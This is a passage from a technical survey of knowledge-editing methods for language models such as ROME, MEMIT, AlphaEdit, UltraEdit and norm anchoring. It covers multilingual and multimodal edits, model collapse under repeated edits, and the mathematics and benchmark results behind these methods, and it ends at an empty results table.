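Even short pieces of knowledge don't always fit a triple. An apple can be red or green but not transparent, so a question about its color has several right answers, and a test that accepts only one object can't score it fairly. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) found that MEMIT worked poorly on such judgments. Their version, MEMIT-CSK, improved the results by trying edits at tokens other than the subject and by choosing the layers differently.

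Scoring is even harder when the new commonsense knowledge is free text. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) uses GPT-4 to judge how similar the edited model's text is to the reference. Its method, DEM, chooses which layers to edit for each request. *ConKE* (2024) tries to make such edits generalize better by adding related knowledge to the request. It replaces entities and events with more general concepts, then generates new examples of those concepts.

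Editing a concept means changing its definition. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) represents a concept as a name and a definition, such as "publisher" and "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". Victoria University Press is an instance of this concept. If an edit gives "publisher" an unrelated definition, the model should stop classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher.

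In tests with ROME, *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after an edit to a concept's definition, the model usually gave the new definition but still assigned the old instances to the concept. Concept edits also succeeded less often than the same number of factual edits and damaged the model's general abilities faster. The ripple effect is unusual because one concept edit may have to change the answers about thousands of instances.

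### Other languages

After an English edit changes who the model names as president of the United States, a user may ask in German about the president of the "Vereinigte Staaten". The subject's last token is different in German, so its key is different too. ROME shifts the output for another key only as far as that key overlaps with the edited one, so the edit carries over to German only to the extent that the model represents the two names similarly in the edited layer. The shift must also lead to the right tokens. "Donald Trump" is spelled the same in German but not in Russian or Chinese, so a vector that favors the English tokens may not help in those languages. A shared script can make transfer easier because the subject's names may be similar and the answer may be spelled identically.

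The benchmark results fit this account. In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) translated zsRE into Chinese and found that edits made in one language worked less well in the other. On MLaKE, a 2024 benchmark in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, edits transferred better between languages of the same family. BMIKE-53, also from 2024, tests in-context editing in 53 languages. Languages with non-Latin scripts still did worse, partly because models answered in the wrong language. A mismatch between stored keys can't be the cause here, because the prompt contains the new fact.

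An operator could submit the edit separately in each language, but the edits may interfere with each other. Suppose the English and German keys are identical, with $s = 1.25$ as in the two-dimensional example from the ROME section. If both edits need the same shift, MEMIT writes 71% of it, compared with 56% for one edit alone. If they need different shifts because the answers are spelled differently, each prompt gets 36% of its own shift and 36% of the other language's shift.

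LangEdit (2025) uses a null-space constraint to keep each language's update out of the directions that earlier languages used. This protects the earlier edits, but it leaves little room for a new edit when two languages share nearly the same key. ReMaKE (2023) avoids the conflict by storing the facts outside the model. It retrieves the relevant fact, even if the query is in another language, and adds it to the prompt. This works only if the retriever can match texts across languages and the model can apply a fact stated in one language when it answers in another.

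### Images

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors that its language model processes together with the words of a question about it. If the model sees a photo of the Space Needle and says the building is in Toronto, it may have recognized the Space Needle but stored the wrong city. Or it may have mistaken the building for Toronto's CN Tower, in which case its stored facts could all be right.

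These errors need different edits. In the first case, an ordinary text edit could correct the fact if the model uses the same stored fact when it sees a photo. In the second, changing the fact the model retrieved would make it place the CN Tower in Seattle, and it would still misidentify the building. Asking the model to name the building in the photo, and then asking about the Space Needle in text alone, can help distinguish the two errors.

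The question "Which city is this building in?", asked about a photo, doesn't name the building, so an editor like ROME has no subject token to work with. A key taken at "building" would depend on the photo, and another photo of the Space Needle, taken at night or from below, might produce a different key.

Benchmarks for editing multimodal models test images and text separately. MMEdit, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2023), covers answering questions about images and captioning them. It tests generalization with reworded questions and altered images. It tests locality on questions with and without images, because an edit involving an image can also damage the model's answers to text-only questions. VLKEB (2024) also tests portability.

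MMKE-Bench (2025) moves from short answers to free-text descriptions. Besides entities, it covers the meanings of things such as gestures, and facts only one user would know, such as the name of a pet. None of the methods tested on it did best on every criterion, and edits to meanings and user-specific facts were especially hard. These edits combine the difficulties of images with those of long texts, and the methods built for long texts don't yet handle both. Jiang and colleagues list the restriction to text as one of AnyEdit's main limitations.

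## How repeated edits damage a model (findings from 2024)

Editing can make a model forget earlier edits, change its answers about unrelated facts, or lose general abilities such as writing coherent text. Reliability at the end of a sequence of edits measures the first kind of damage and locality measures the second, but neither measures general ability well. The first papers on ROME and MEMIT tested general ability only by checking how fluent the model's text was.

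### Collapse after a single edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, after which the model generated only meaningless text. To find out how common this was, they applied single edits from zsRE and CounterFact, restoring the original weights after each one. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as model collapse. The unedited models had perplexities between 37 and 68.

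ROME caused no collapses on zsRE, but on CounterFact it collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 68.1% to 0.1%. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 78.5% to 50.9%, about the level of guessing.

These cases make up less than 0.5% of CounterFact, so they hardly affect an average. Locality scores didn't reveal them either. One edit changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft and raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275, but its locality score was perfect. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and scored zero on locality, although perplexity and PIQA accuracy stayed almost the same.

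### Mismatched keys in ROME's code

ROME's formula divides by $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is always positive. But the original code mixed the averaged key, here $\bar k$, with a second key $k_u$, taken from the prompt without a prefix. The code computed

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{k_u^{\top}C^{-1}\bar k}.$$

The mismatch does little harm when the two keys are similar, but when they differ greatly, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the weight change very large.

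In the two-dimensional example from the ROME section, let $\bar k = (1,1)$ and $k_u = (3,\,-0.7)$. The denominator is then 0.05 instead of 1.25, and the row vector is $(5,\,20)$ instead of $(0.2,\,0.8)$. The disturbance to ordinary keys rises from 1.6 to 745. The new matrix still returns exactly $v$ for $k_u$, so the layer's output is right for the edited subject but badly wrong for other keys.

The facts that caused collapse fit this explanation. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, their subjects were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". The first token has no earlier text to draw on, so its key can differ greatly from the same word's key after a prefix. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 more facts of this kind, and 469 of them each made GPT-2 XL collapse after one ROME edit. In Llama-2-7B, the subjects were usually names ending in a period,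 such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Their last token isn't the first token of the prompt, so position alone can't explain those cases.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested C-ROME, a version of ROME that uses the prefixed key throughout. The edited models stayed stable, but they often failed to give the new answer in the cases that had caused collapse, because the test prompts had no prefix and produced a different key. Adding a random prefix to these prompts raised reliability to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but generalization was still only 17% and 33%, respectively. Users would also have to add a prefix when asking such questions.

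R-ROME also removes the mismatch. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), a sequence of edits to GPT-J with the original code included one "disabling edit", which made a large change to the weights and immediately reduced performance on other tasks. With R-ROME, the weight change was orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly. The paper reports that the model kept its general abilities and, after 5,000 edits, did much better on the editing criteria than with the original code.

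### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Correcting the code doesn't solve the problem for other editors. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases in long sequences of edits. At first, the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses the ability to recall edits, perform tasks or accept new edits.

Yang and colleagues measured general ability after short sequences of edits. They applied the 107 CounterFact facts that had caused collapse in at least one model ("hard" facts) and, separately, 107 other facts chosen at random ("normal" facts). The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text from four choices, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

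| Editor | Facts | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Normal | 57.6% | 29.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | Normal | 51.6% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | Normal | 78.0% | 56.6% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | Normal | 70.7% | 47.5% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| ROME | Hard | 54.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
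| MEMIT | Hard | 52.6% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

ROME's failure on the hard facts is unsurprising, since Yang and colleagues chose facts on which ROME had already failed. MEMIT's failure is more informative because MEMIT hadn't caused collapse in single edits, and its formula has no denominator that mismatched keys could bring close to zero. The MEMIT model lost nearly all its accuracy on Natural Questions even when edited with the normal facts. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT avoided collapse on the hard facts, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

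Longer sequences of edits damage models even when the editing method was designed for such sequences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100 and tested the model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Performance fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits with either MEMIT or RECT, an editor that restricts which weights change. With AlphaEdit, performance collapsed after 8,000 edits.

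The three losses don't always occur together. Ren and colleagues tested editors on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, and had it generate its answers. After a sequence of AlphaEdit edits, reliability was 46%, about the same as the 43% for single edits, so the model had not lost its earlier edits. But accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 15.5% to 8%. Scores on mathematics problems stayed close to the original model's after 100 AlphaEdit edits. ROME caused all three losses. It lowered mathematics accuracy by an average of 2.7 points after ten edits. After 100, mathematics accuracy was almost zero, reliability was 1%, and accuracy on unrelated questions was zero.

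### Damage to the strongest directions in the weights

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why edits that each do little harm eventually destroy a model. Zhang and colleagues examine the edited weight matrices, using the singular value decomposition

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The dominant directions are those with the largest $\sigma_i$.

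Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama 3 from only the largest terms of their singular value decompositions. Terms that made up 5% of the sum of all singular values recovered 62.6% of the model's original performance on GLUE. The researchers then added random noise of the same total size to different groups of directions. Noise in the dominant directions sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest had little or no effect. This was true for both input and output directions.

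Finally, they applied 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Reliability, generalization and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

The timing only partly supports the idea that damage to these directions is the cause. Zhang and colleagues also compared the dominant part of each matrix as a whole, defined as the terms that make up the top 10% of the singular-value sum. This measure dropped sharply only after about round 15, roughly 500 edits after the model's performance began to fall. The gradual rotation of single directions may have caused the earlier decline, but the overall measure is of little use for predicting collapse.

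Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Zhang and colleagues, who removed the part of each update that affected the dominant directions. The edited models kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits. However, this filter also limited how much the weights grew. In GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT but only to 163 with the filter. The benefit could therefore come from smaller updates as well as from protecting particular directions.

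### Small changes in weak hidden-state directions

Ren and colleagues studied hidden states instead of weights. They ran 100,000 text samples through a model, recorded the MLP output $h$ in a given layer, and found the directions along which these vectors vary. The vectors vary very little in some directions, which they call dimensional collapse. This is a property of the unedited model and is different from model collapse.

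Let $\sigma_k$ now be the singular value of the matrix of recorded hidden states for direction $u_k$, and $n$ the number of samples. The typical variation in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{|u_k^{\top}\Delta h|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|u_k^{\top}\Delta h|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose an edit moves the hidden state by 0.01 in each of two directions, and the hidden state typically varies by 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. $R_k$ is then 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second. If later edits keep moving the hidden state the same way, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through later layers and eventually damage the model's knowledge and reasoning.

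To test this, they correlated the median $R_k$, averaged over the edited layers, with scores on the four editing criteria as edits accumulated. A Spearman correlation of –1 means that a score always falls as $R_k$ rises.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | –0.86 | –0.86 | –0.91 | –0.86 |
| MEMIT | –0.96 | –0.42 | –0.73 | –0.81 |
| WISE | –0.77 | –0.08 | –0.49 | –0.66 |
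| AlphaEdit | –0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

None of AlphaEdit's correlations is statistically significant. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit restricts its updates to directions chosen to protect existing knowledge. The correlations for ROME and MEMIT are strong, but they are weak evidence of causation. The reported p-values imply only nine measurement points per editor, and both $R_k$ and damage tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

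Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raise further doubts, because the ratio $R_k$ after a single edit doesn't predict which editor will fail. With AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, $R_k$ was above 1 in about 99.9% of directions in most of the layers tested. With MEND, it was above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions. Yet MEND's scores quickly fell almost to zero as edits accumulated, while AlphaEdit's held up much better.

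Some of these figures may also reflect how Ren and colleagues sampled or measured the hidden states. In layer 30, the average change was 9.00 and the largest was 23.10 for all three editors, even though the editors compute different updates. When Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest directions before and after AlphaEdit edits, the similarity was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. If damage were accumulating, it shouldn't almost disappear after the second edit and return by the fourth.

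Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive theory. They say that a large $R_k$ signals a structural risk but doesn't directly imply that the model will fail, and they don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning. They do assume that single edits cause small changes and that the directions stay stable, which holds only for short sequences. They say weight editing may still work under careful constraints.

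### Whether the two explanations conflict

One explanation concerns strong directions and the other weak ones, but these are directions of different things. The MLP output is $h = Wk$, so if the columns of $K$ are the keys from the text samples (with their average subtracted), the hidden states vary according to

$$HH^{\top} = W\,(KK^{\top})\,W^{\top}.$$

This depends on the keys as well as the weights. If keys varied equally in every direction, the weak hidden-state directions would be the weak output directions of $W$, and one account would place the danger in the strongest directions of $W$ while the other placed it in the weakest. Real keys vary unequally, so the weak directions of the hidden states and of $W$ may differ. A single edit can also rotate a strong direction in the weights and cause a relatively large change in a weak hidden-state direction.

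The accounts differ on which part of an update causes the damage. The evidence so far points to changes in the dominant weight directions. Noise in the weak output directions did little harm, and a model did not collapse after 10,000 edits when the filter confined updates to the weaker directions. Both results would be surprising if large relative changes in weak directions were enough to cause collapse, at least where the weak directions of the weights and hidden states overlap. But neither paper measured that overlap, and the filter also changed the size of the updates.

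Researchers could test this directly by splitting each update into a part that affects the dominant weight directions and a part that affects the weak hidden-state directions, scaling both to the same size, and applying each to a separate copy of the model. They could then see which copy loses general ability first. If both copies kept their general ability when the updates were the size of typical early edits but lost it when the updates were much larger, weight growth would explain the damage better than either set of directions.

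## Weight updates that survive long sequences of edits (2024 to 2026)

Editors such as MEMIT compute each change to the weights as if no edit had come before it. Researchers have tried to make long sequences of edits safer by trimming the changes, limiting their effect on existing knowledge, controlling their size, or accounting for all earlier edits.

### Trimming each change after computing it

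The simplest remedies work with any editor that changes weights. They remove part of the change $\Delta$ that the editor computes and add the rest to the weights.

RECT (2024) sets the smallest entries of $\Delta$ to zero. AdaEdit (2025) splits $\Delta$ into its singular components and discards those with small singular values. PRUNE, proposed in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, instead shrinks the largest singular values to keep the condition number low. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. When it is high, a small relative change in the input can cause a much larger relative change in the output. NMKE (2025) uses a sparse mask to select the neurons each edit may affect.

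In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues added three trimming methods, RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit, to an editor that ignores earlier edits, and inserted CounterFact facts into Llama 3 one at a time. All three delayed the collapse, but the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits. Trimming makes each update smaller without changing how the updates add up, so if every update were half as large, the total would reach the same size after twice as many edits. Stronger trimming also removes more of the edit itself, which lowers reliability.

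### AlphaEdit: using directions that ordinary keys leave free

AlphaEdit, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, restricts the change before computing it. Let the columns of $K_0$ again be ordinary keys. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix $P$ that removes the part of a vector lying along these keys, so $PK_0 = 0$. It then allows only changes with $\Delta = \Delta P$. For such a change,

$$\Delta K_0 = \Delta P K_0 = 0,$$

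so the matrix returns the same values for ordinary keys as before.

Earlier edits need protection too. Let the columns of $K_p$ be their keys, and let $k$ and $r$ be the key and residual of the new edit. Among the allowed changes, AlphaEdit looks for the one that minimizes

$$\|\Delta k - r\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The first term makes the edit, the second penalizes changes to the values of earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. Setting the derivative to zero within the allowed directions gives

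$$(\Delta k - r)k^{\top}P + \Delta K_pK_p^{\top}P + \mu\Delta = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = r\,k^{\top}P\,\big(kk^{\top}P + K_pK_p^{\top}P + \mu I\big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the ordinary keys lie only along $(1,0)$, the new key is $k = (1,1)$, there are no earlier edits, and $\mu = 1$. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad kk^{\top}P + I = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta = r\,\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

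The output for $(1,0)$ doesn't change, and the output for $k$ moves by half the residual. If an earlier edit had used the same key, the output for $k$ would move by only a third of the residual. The protection therefore also makes it harder to edit the same subject again, even when the old edit is out of date.

A large sample of ordinary keys has an invertible $C$, as the ROME derivation requires. The keys therefore span every direction, and an exact $P$ would be zero. AlphaEdit instead treats directions that ordinary keys barely use as unused, so it preserves those keys' values only approximately.

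Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, applied 20,000 zsRE edits in groups of 100. AlphaEdit's reliability was 86.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 50.2% on GPT-J, but zero on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.9% to 26.3% on the Llama model. These scores count an answer as correct if it is the model's top choice, even though the model might not produce it in ordinary generation. AlphaEdit scored much lower when Ren and colleagues tested it on a different model and had that model generate its answers.

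### Normalizing gradients across the stream

UltraEdit (2025) needs neither a named subject nor a search for a target value. Like MEND, it starts from the key $k$ and the gradient $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the value, but it has no trained network. It joins the two into one vector $z$ and standardizes every entry:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over all edits so far. UltraEdit updates both with each new group of edits. For example, if a gradient entry has averaged 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a new value of 0.014 becomes 2.

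Splitting $\tilde z$ gives a standardized key $\tilde k$ and gradient $\tilde\delta$. For each edit, UltraEdit sets the target shift in the value to $-\gamma\|\tilde k\|^2\tilde\delta$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed step size. It then combines the shifts for the whole group into one weight change with MALMEN's least-squares formula, using the original keys. UltraEdit takes 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

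The formula contains no earlier keys, so it is not obvious why old edits survive. Ma and colleagues attribute their survival to the subtraction of the mean. The gradients of different edits share a common part, which would push the weights the same way in every update if it were not subtracted. The remainder is mostly specific to each fact, so the updates point in nearly unrelated directions and their sum grows more slowly. Ten thousand changes of equal size add up to 10,000 times one change if they all point the same way, but only 100 times if they are at right angles to each other. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between successive UltraEdit updates stayed close to zero over 20,000 edits.

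The accompanying proof is less conclusive. It assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues, and uses this to show that each update has a bounded size. Bounded updates don't imply that the distribution stabilizes, so the proof doesn't justify its assumption. Ma and colleagues support the assumption by showing that the running estimates change less and less, but a running average does this by construction, since the hundredth group contributes only 1% of the data.

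The experiment without normalization is also weaker evidence than it seems that normalization makes editing stable. Ma and colleagues describe the result on Mistral-7B as a dramatic collapse, because reliability was 39.13%, against 78.90% with normalization. But the unedited model scored 39.14%, and its other four scores were also almost identical, so the edits had done nothing. Raw gradients are tiny, so the same step size would produce tiny updates. The comparison shows that normalization gives the updates a workable size, but testing its effect on stability would require a larger step size for the version without it.

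Early edits can help later ones. When Ma and colleagues applied only the second half of a sequence, these edits succeeded less often than when the first half had come before them, presumably because the running statistics were then more accurate. Their editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with a warm-up of 2,000 extra edits, or 20,000 for very long sequences. It also replaces the entry-by-entry scaling of gradients with full whitening,

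$$\tilde\delta = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\delta - m),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix and $m$ is now the mean gradient. This removes correlations between entries as well as differences in scale. On 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes in Wikidata, leaving out the warm-up lowered reliability on Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 77.0%, and leaving out the whitening lowered it to 75.1%. UltraEdit scored 76.0%, so the gains are modest.

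The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 edits per update.

| Editor | zsRE, 20,000 edits: reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions | WikiBigEdit, 500,000 edits: reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | – | – | – |
| RLEdit | 91.1% | 89.6% | 41.4% | – | – | – |
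| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

Accuracy on unrelated questions rose well above the unedited model's, so many of those answers must have changed. On FEVER, a set of claims to label as true or false, the unedited Llama model got 0.3% of the unrelated claims right, and the model edited with StableEdit got 69.2%. The edits can't have taught the model whether thousands of other claims were true, but they could have taught it the expected form of the answer. Some of the gains on other datasets may have the same cause.

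In the longest runs, on a benchmark built for UltraEdit, the scores of RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit stayed fairly level up to two million edits, or 20,000 weight updates of 100 edits each. The tests of general language ability stopped at 30,000 edits, when all three were still close to the original model. As in the zsRE tests, the editing scores are based on the model's top choice, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that matching tokens may not show whether an edit has really succeeded.

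### Norm anchoring

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, attribute collapse in ROME-like editors to a feedback loop between the weights and the target values. To see how it works, take ROME's update without the matrix $C$:

$$W_n = W_{n-1} + \frac{(v - W_{n-1}k)\,k^{\top}}{\|k\|^2}.$$

This changes only the part of the matrix that acts on the direction of $k$. Before the edit, that part contributes $\|W_{n-1}k\|^2/\|k\|^2$ to the squared norm of the matrix, and afterwards it contributes $\|v\|^2/\|k\|^2$. Therefore

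$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}k\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The weights grow whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. The editing method searches for each new vector on the already edited model, starting from the one the matrix returns, so larger weights lead to longer target vectors. Writing these into the matrix increases the weights further.

Liu and colleagues measured the squared lengths of both values and found that each rises roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, with the new value's rising faster. As a result, each edit multiplies $\|W\|^2$ by a factor slightly above one on average. With a factor of 1.001, $\|W\|^2$ would be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000. The norms they recorded while editing Llama 3 and GPT-J with MEMIT fit an exponential curve.

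Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, fixes the length of the target value. They first make trial edits on the original model and record the typical length $\tau$ of the new values. In every later edit, they keep the direction of the value but reset its length:

$$v \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If the matrix returns values longer than $\tau$, the next edit replaces a long value with a shorter one, and the norm shrinks. RECT and PRUNE limit each change but not the length of the value it produces, so the feedback can continue.

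They tested this on all 20,877 CounterFact facts and 19,086 zsRE facts, with one edit per update. The table shows Llama-3-8B's scores at the end of each sequence.

| Editor | CounterFact: reliability | Generalization | Locality | zsRE: reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 36.1% | 35.1% | 32.1% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
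| RECT | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PRUNE | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 22.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| UltraEdit | 60.1% | 52.9% | 43.9% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 50.3% |
| RLEdit | 65.4% | 49.2% | 47.9% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 27.0% |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 93.2% | 88.3% | 32.2% |

The CounterFact scores appear to use the lenient metric, which compares the probabilities of two objects and involves no generation. For MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, reliability and locality add up to 100%. This happens when a model assigns the higher probability to the same object whatever the prompt, because that counts as a success on the edit prompt and a failure on the neighbor prompt, or the reverse. These models had therefore stopped responding to the subject, so a reliability of 50% here is no better than the zeros on zsRE.

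Norm anchoring prevented the collapse, but locality on CounterFact still fell by 29 points. Its advantage varies with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit reached 97.3% reliability on zsRE, slightly above norm anchoring's 96.8%, and generalized better on CounterFact. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every other editor clearly degraded the model.

AlphaEdit's 22.3% on zsRE also contrasts with the 86.1% that Ma and colleagues measured after a similar number of edits to a closely related model. They applied the edits in groups of 100, which took about 200 updates instead of 19,086. The number of edits alone is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test is.

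### One objective for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

A batch editor avoids this accumulation because it computes one change to the original weights. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues ask whether a sequential editor can reach exactly the same weights. They start from MEMIT's objective with an adjustable weight on each part:

$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2 .$$

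As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly, which gives ROME for a single edit and EMMET for a batch. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the values of ordinary keys cannot change, which gives AlphaEdit once a small stabilizing term is added. In the AlphaEdit example above, the limit would be $r\,(0,\,1)$, and the stabilizing term halves it. If ordinary keys span every direction, the change shrinks to zero in this second limit.

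For the recursion, set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $C = \lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top}$. After $j$ edits, the batch solution is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$ with

$$A_j = C + \sum_{i\le j} k_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i\le j} r_ik_i^{\top}.$$

The next edit, with key $k$ and residual $r$, adds one term to each sum. Since $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$ and $A_j = A_{j+1} - kk^{\top}$,

$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + rk^{\top} = \Delta_jA_{j+1} + (r - \Delta_jk)\,k^{\top}.$$

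Multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives the update

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + (r - \Delta_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The residual $r$ is the target value minus the original matrix's output. The term in brackets subtracts what earlier edits already contributed for this key. Memory use stays constant because $A$ stays the same size no matter how many edits it includes.

In the two-dimensional MEMIT example, one edit writes 5/9 of its residual. If the same request arrives again, an editor without history writes 5/9 of the remainder, for a total of 80%. The recursion brings the total to 71%, exactly what MEMIT would write for a batch with two copies of the request.

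The equivalence assumes that the keys and residuals stay fixed, so the operator has to keep a copy of the original model and compute them from it. It also assumes that the edited layers are independent, each with its own objective. MEMIT's usual procedure violates the second assumption because changing a lower layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

Liu and colleagues also tested their update with MEMIT's dependent layers, using 10,000 edits on Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, reliability was 89.7% with targets from the original model, 93.8% with targets from the current, edited model, and 92.1% with true batch editing. On zsRE, targets from the edited model raised reliability to 98.3%, above the batch editor's 91.3%. Searching for targets on an edited model is therefore not harmful in itself when the update takes all earlier edits into account.

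### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much each kind of editor can increase the norm of the weights after $t$ edits. Here $C_r$ is the length of the longest residual, $C_k$ is the length of the longest key, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the average squared component of the keys in any direction. The last column shows their simplest case, a matrix with a single weight in which every key and residual equals 1.

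| Editor | Upper bound on the added norm | Single weight after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 5,000 |
| Adds earlier keys to the regularizer | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | 8.8 |
| Recursion equal to batch editing | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | 1.0 |

The growth is linear without history, at most logarithmic with it, and bounded by a constant for the recursion. Trimming methods such as RECT can't raise the limit and don't change its form.

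The single-weight case also shows why the bounds differ. The first two editors measure each residual from the current weight, so a constant residual of 1 keeps moving the target away. The recursion measures it from the original weight, so the target stays at 1. With a fixed target of 1, none of the three would push the weight past it. The gap between the bounds therefore depends on targets that move as the model changes, which also drive the feedback loop in the norm-anchoring paper. The bounds assume that residuals have a maximum length, but Liu and colleagues note that in practice this maximum can rise with the weights. Norms can therefore explode near collapse despite a linear bound.

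The proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds also require the edits' keys to span every direction. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so this takes at least 14,336 edits, more than the 10,000 in the experiments. The bounds therefore don't strictly apply to these runs, though the measured norms followed the predicted ranking. The norms still rose slowly with the recursion. On Qwen3-8B, between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the norm rose from 170 to 212 in layer 4 and from 181 to 189 in layer 6.

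### Ten thousand single edits to Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues applied the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT to five layers of Qwen3-8B, one CounterFact edit at a time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
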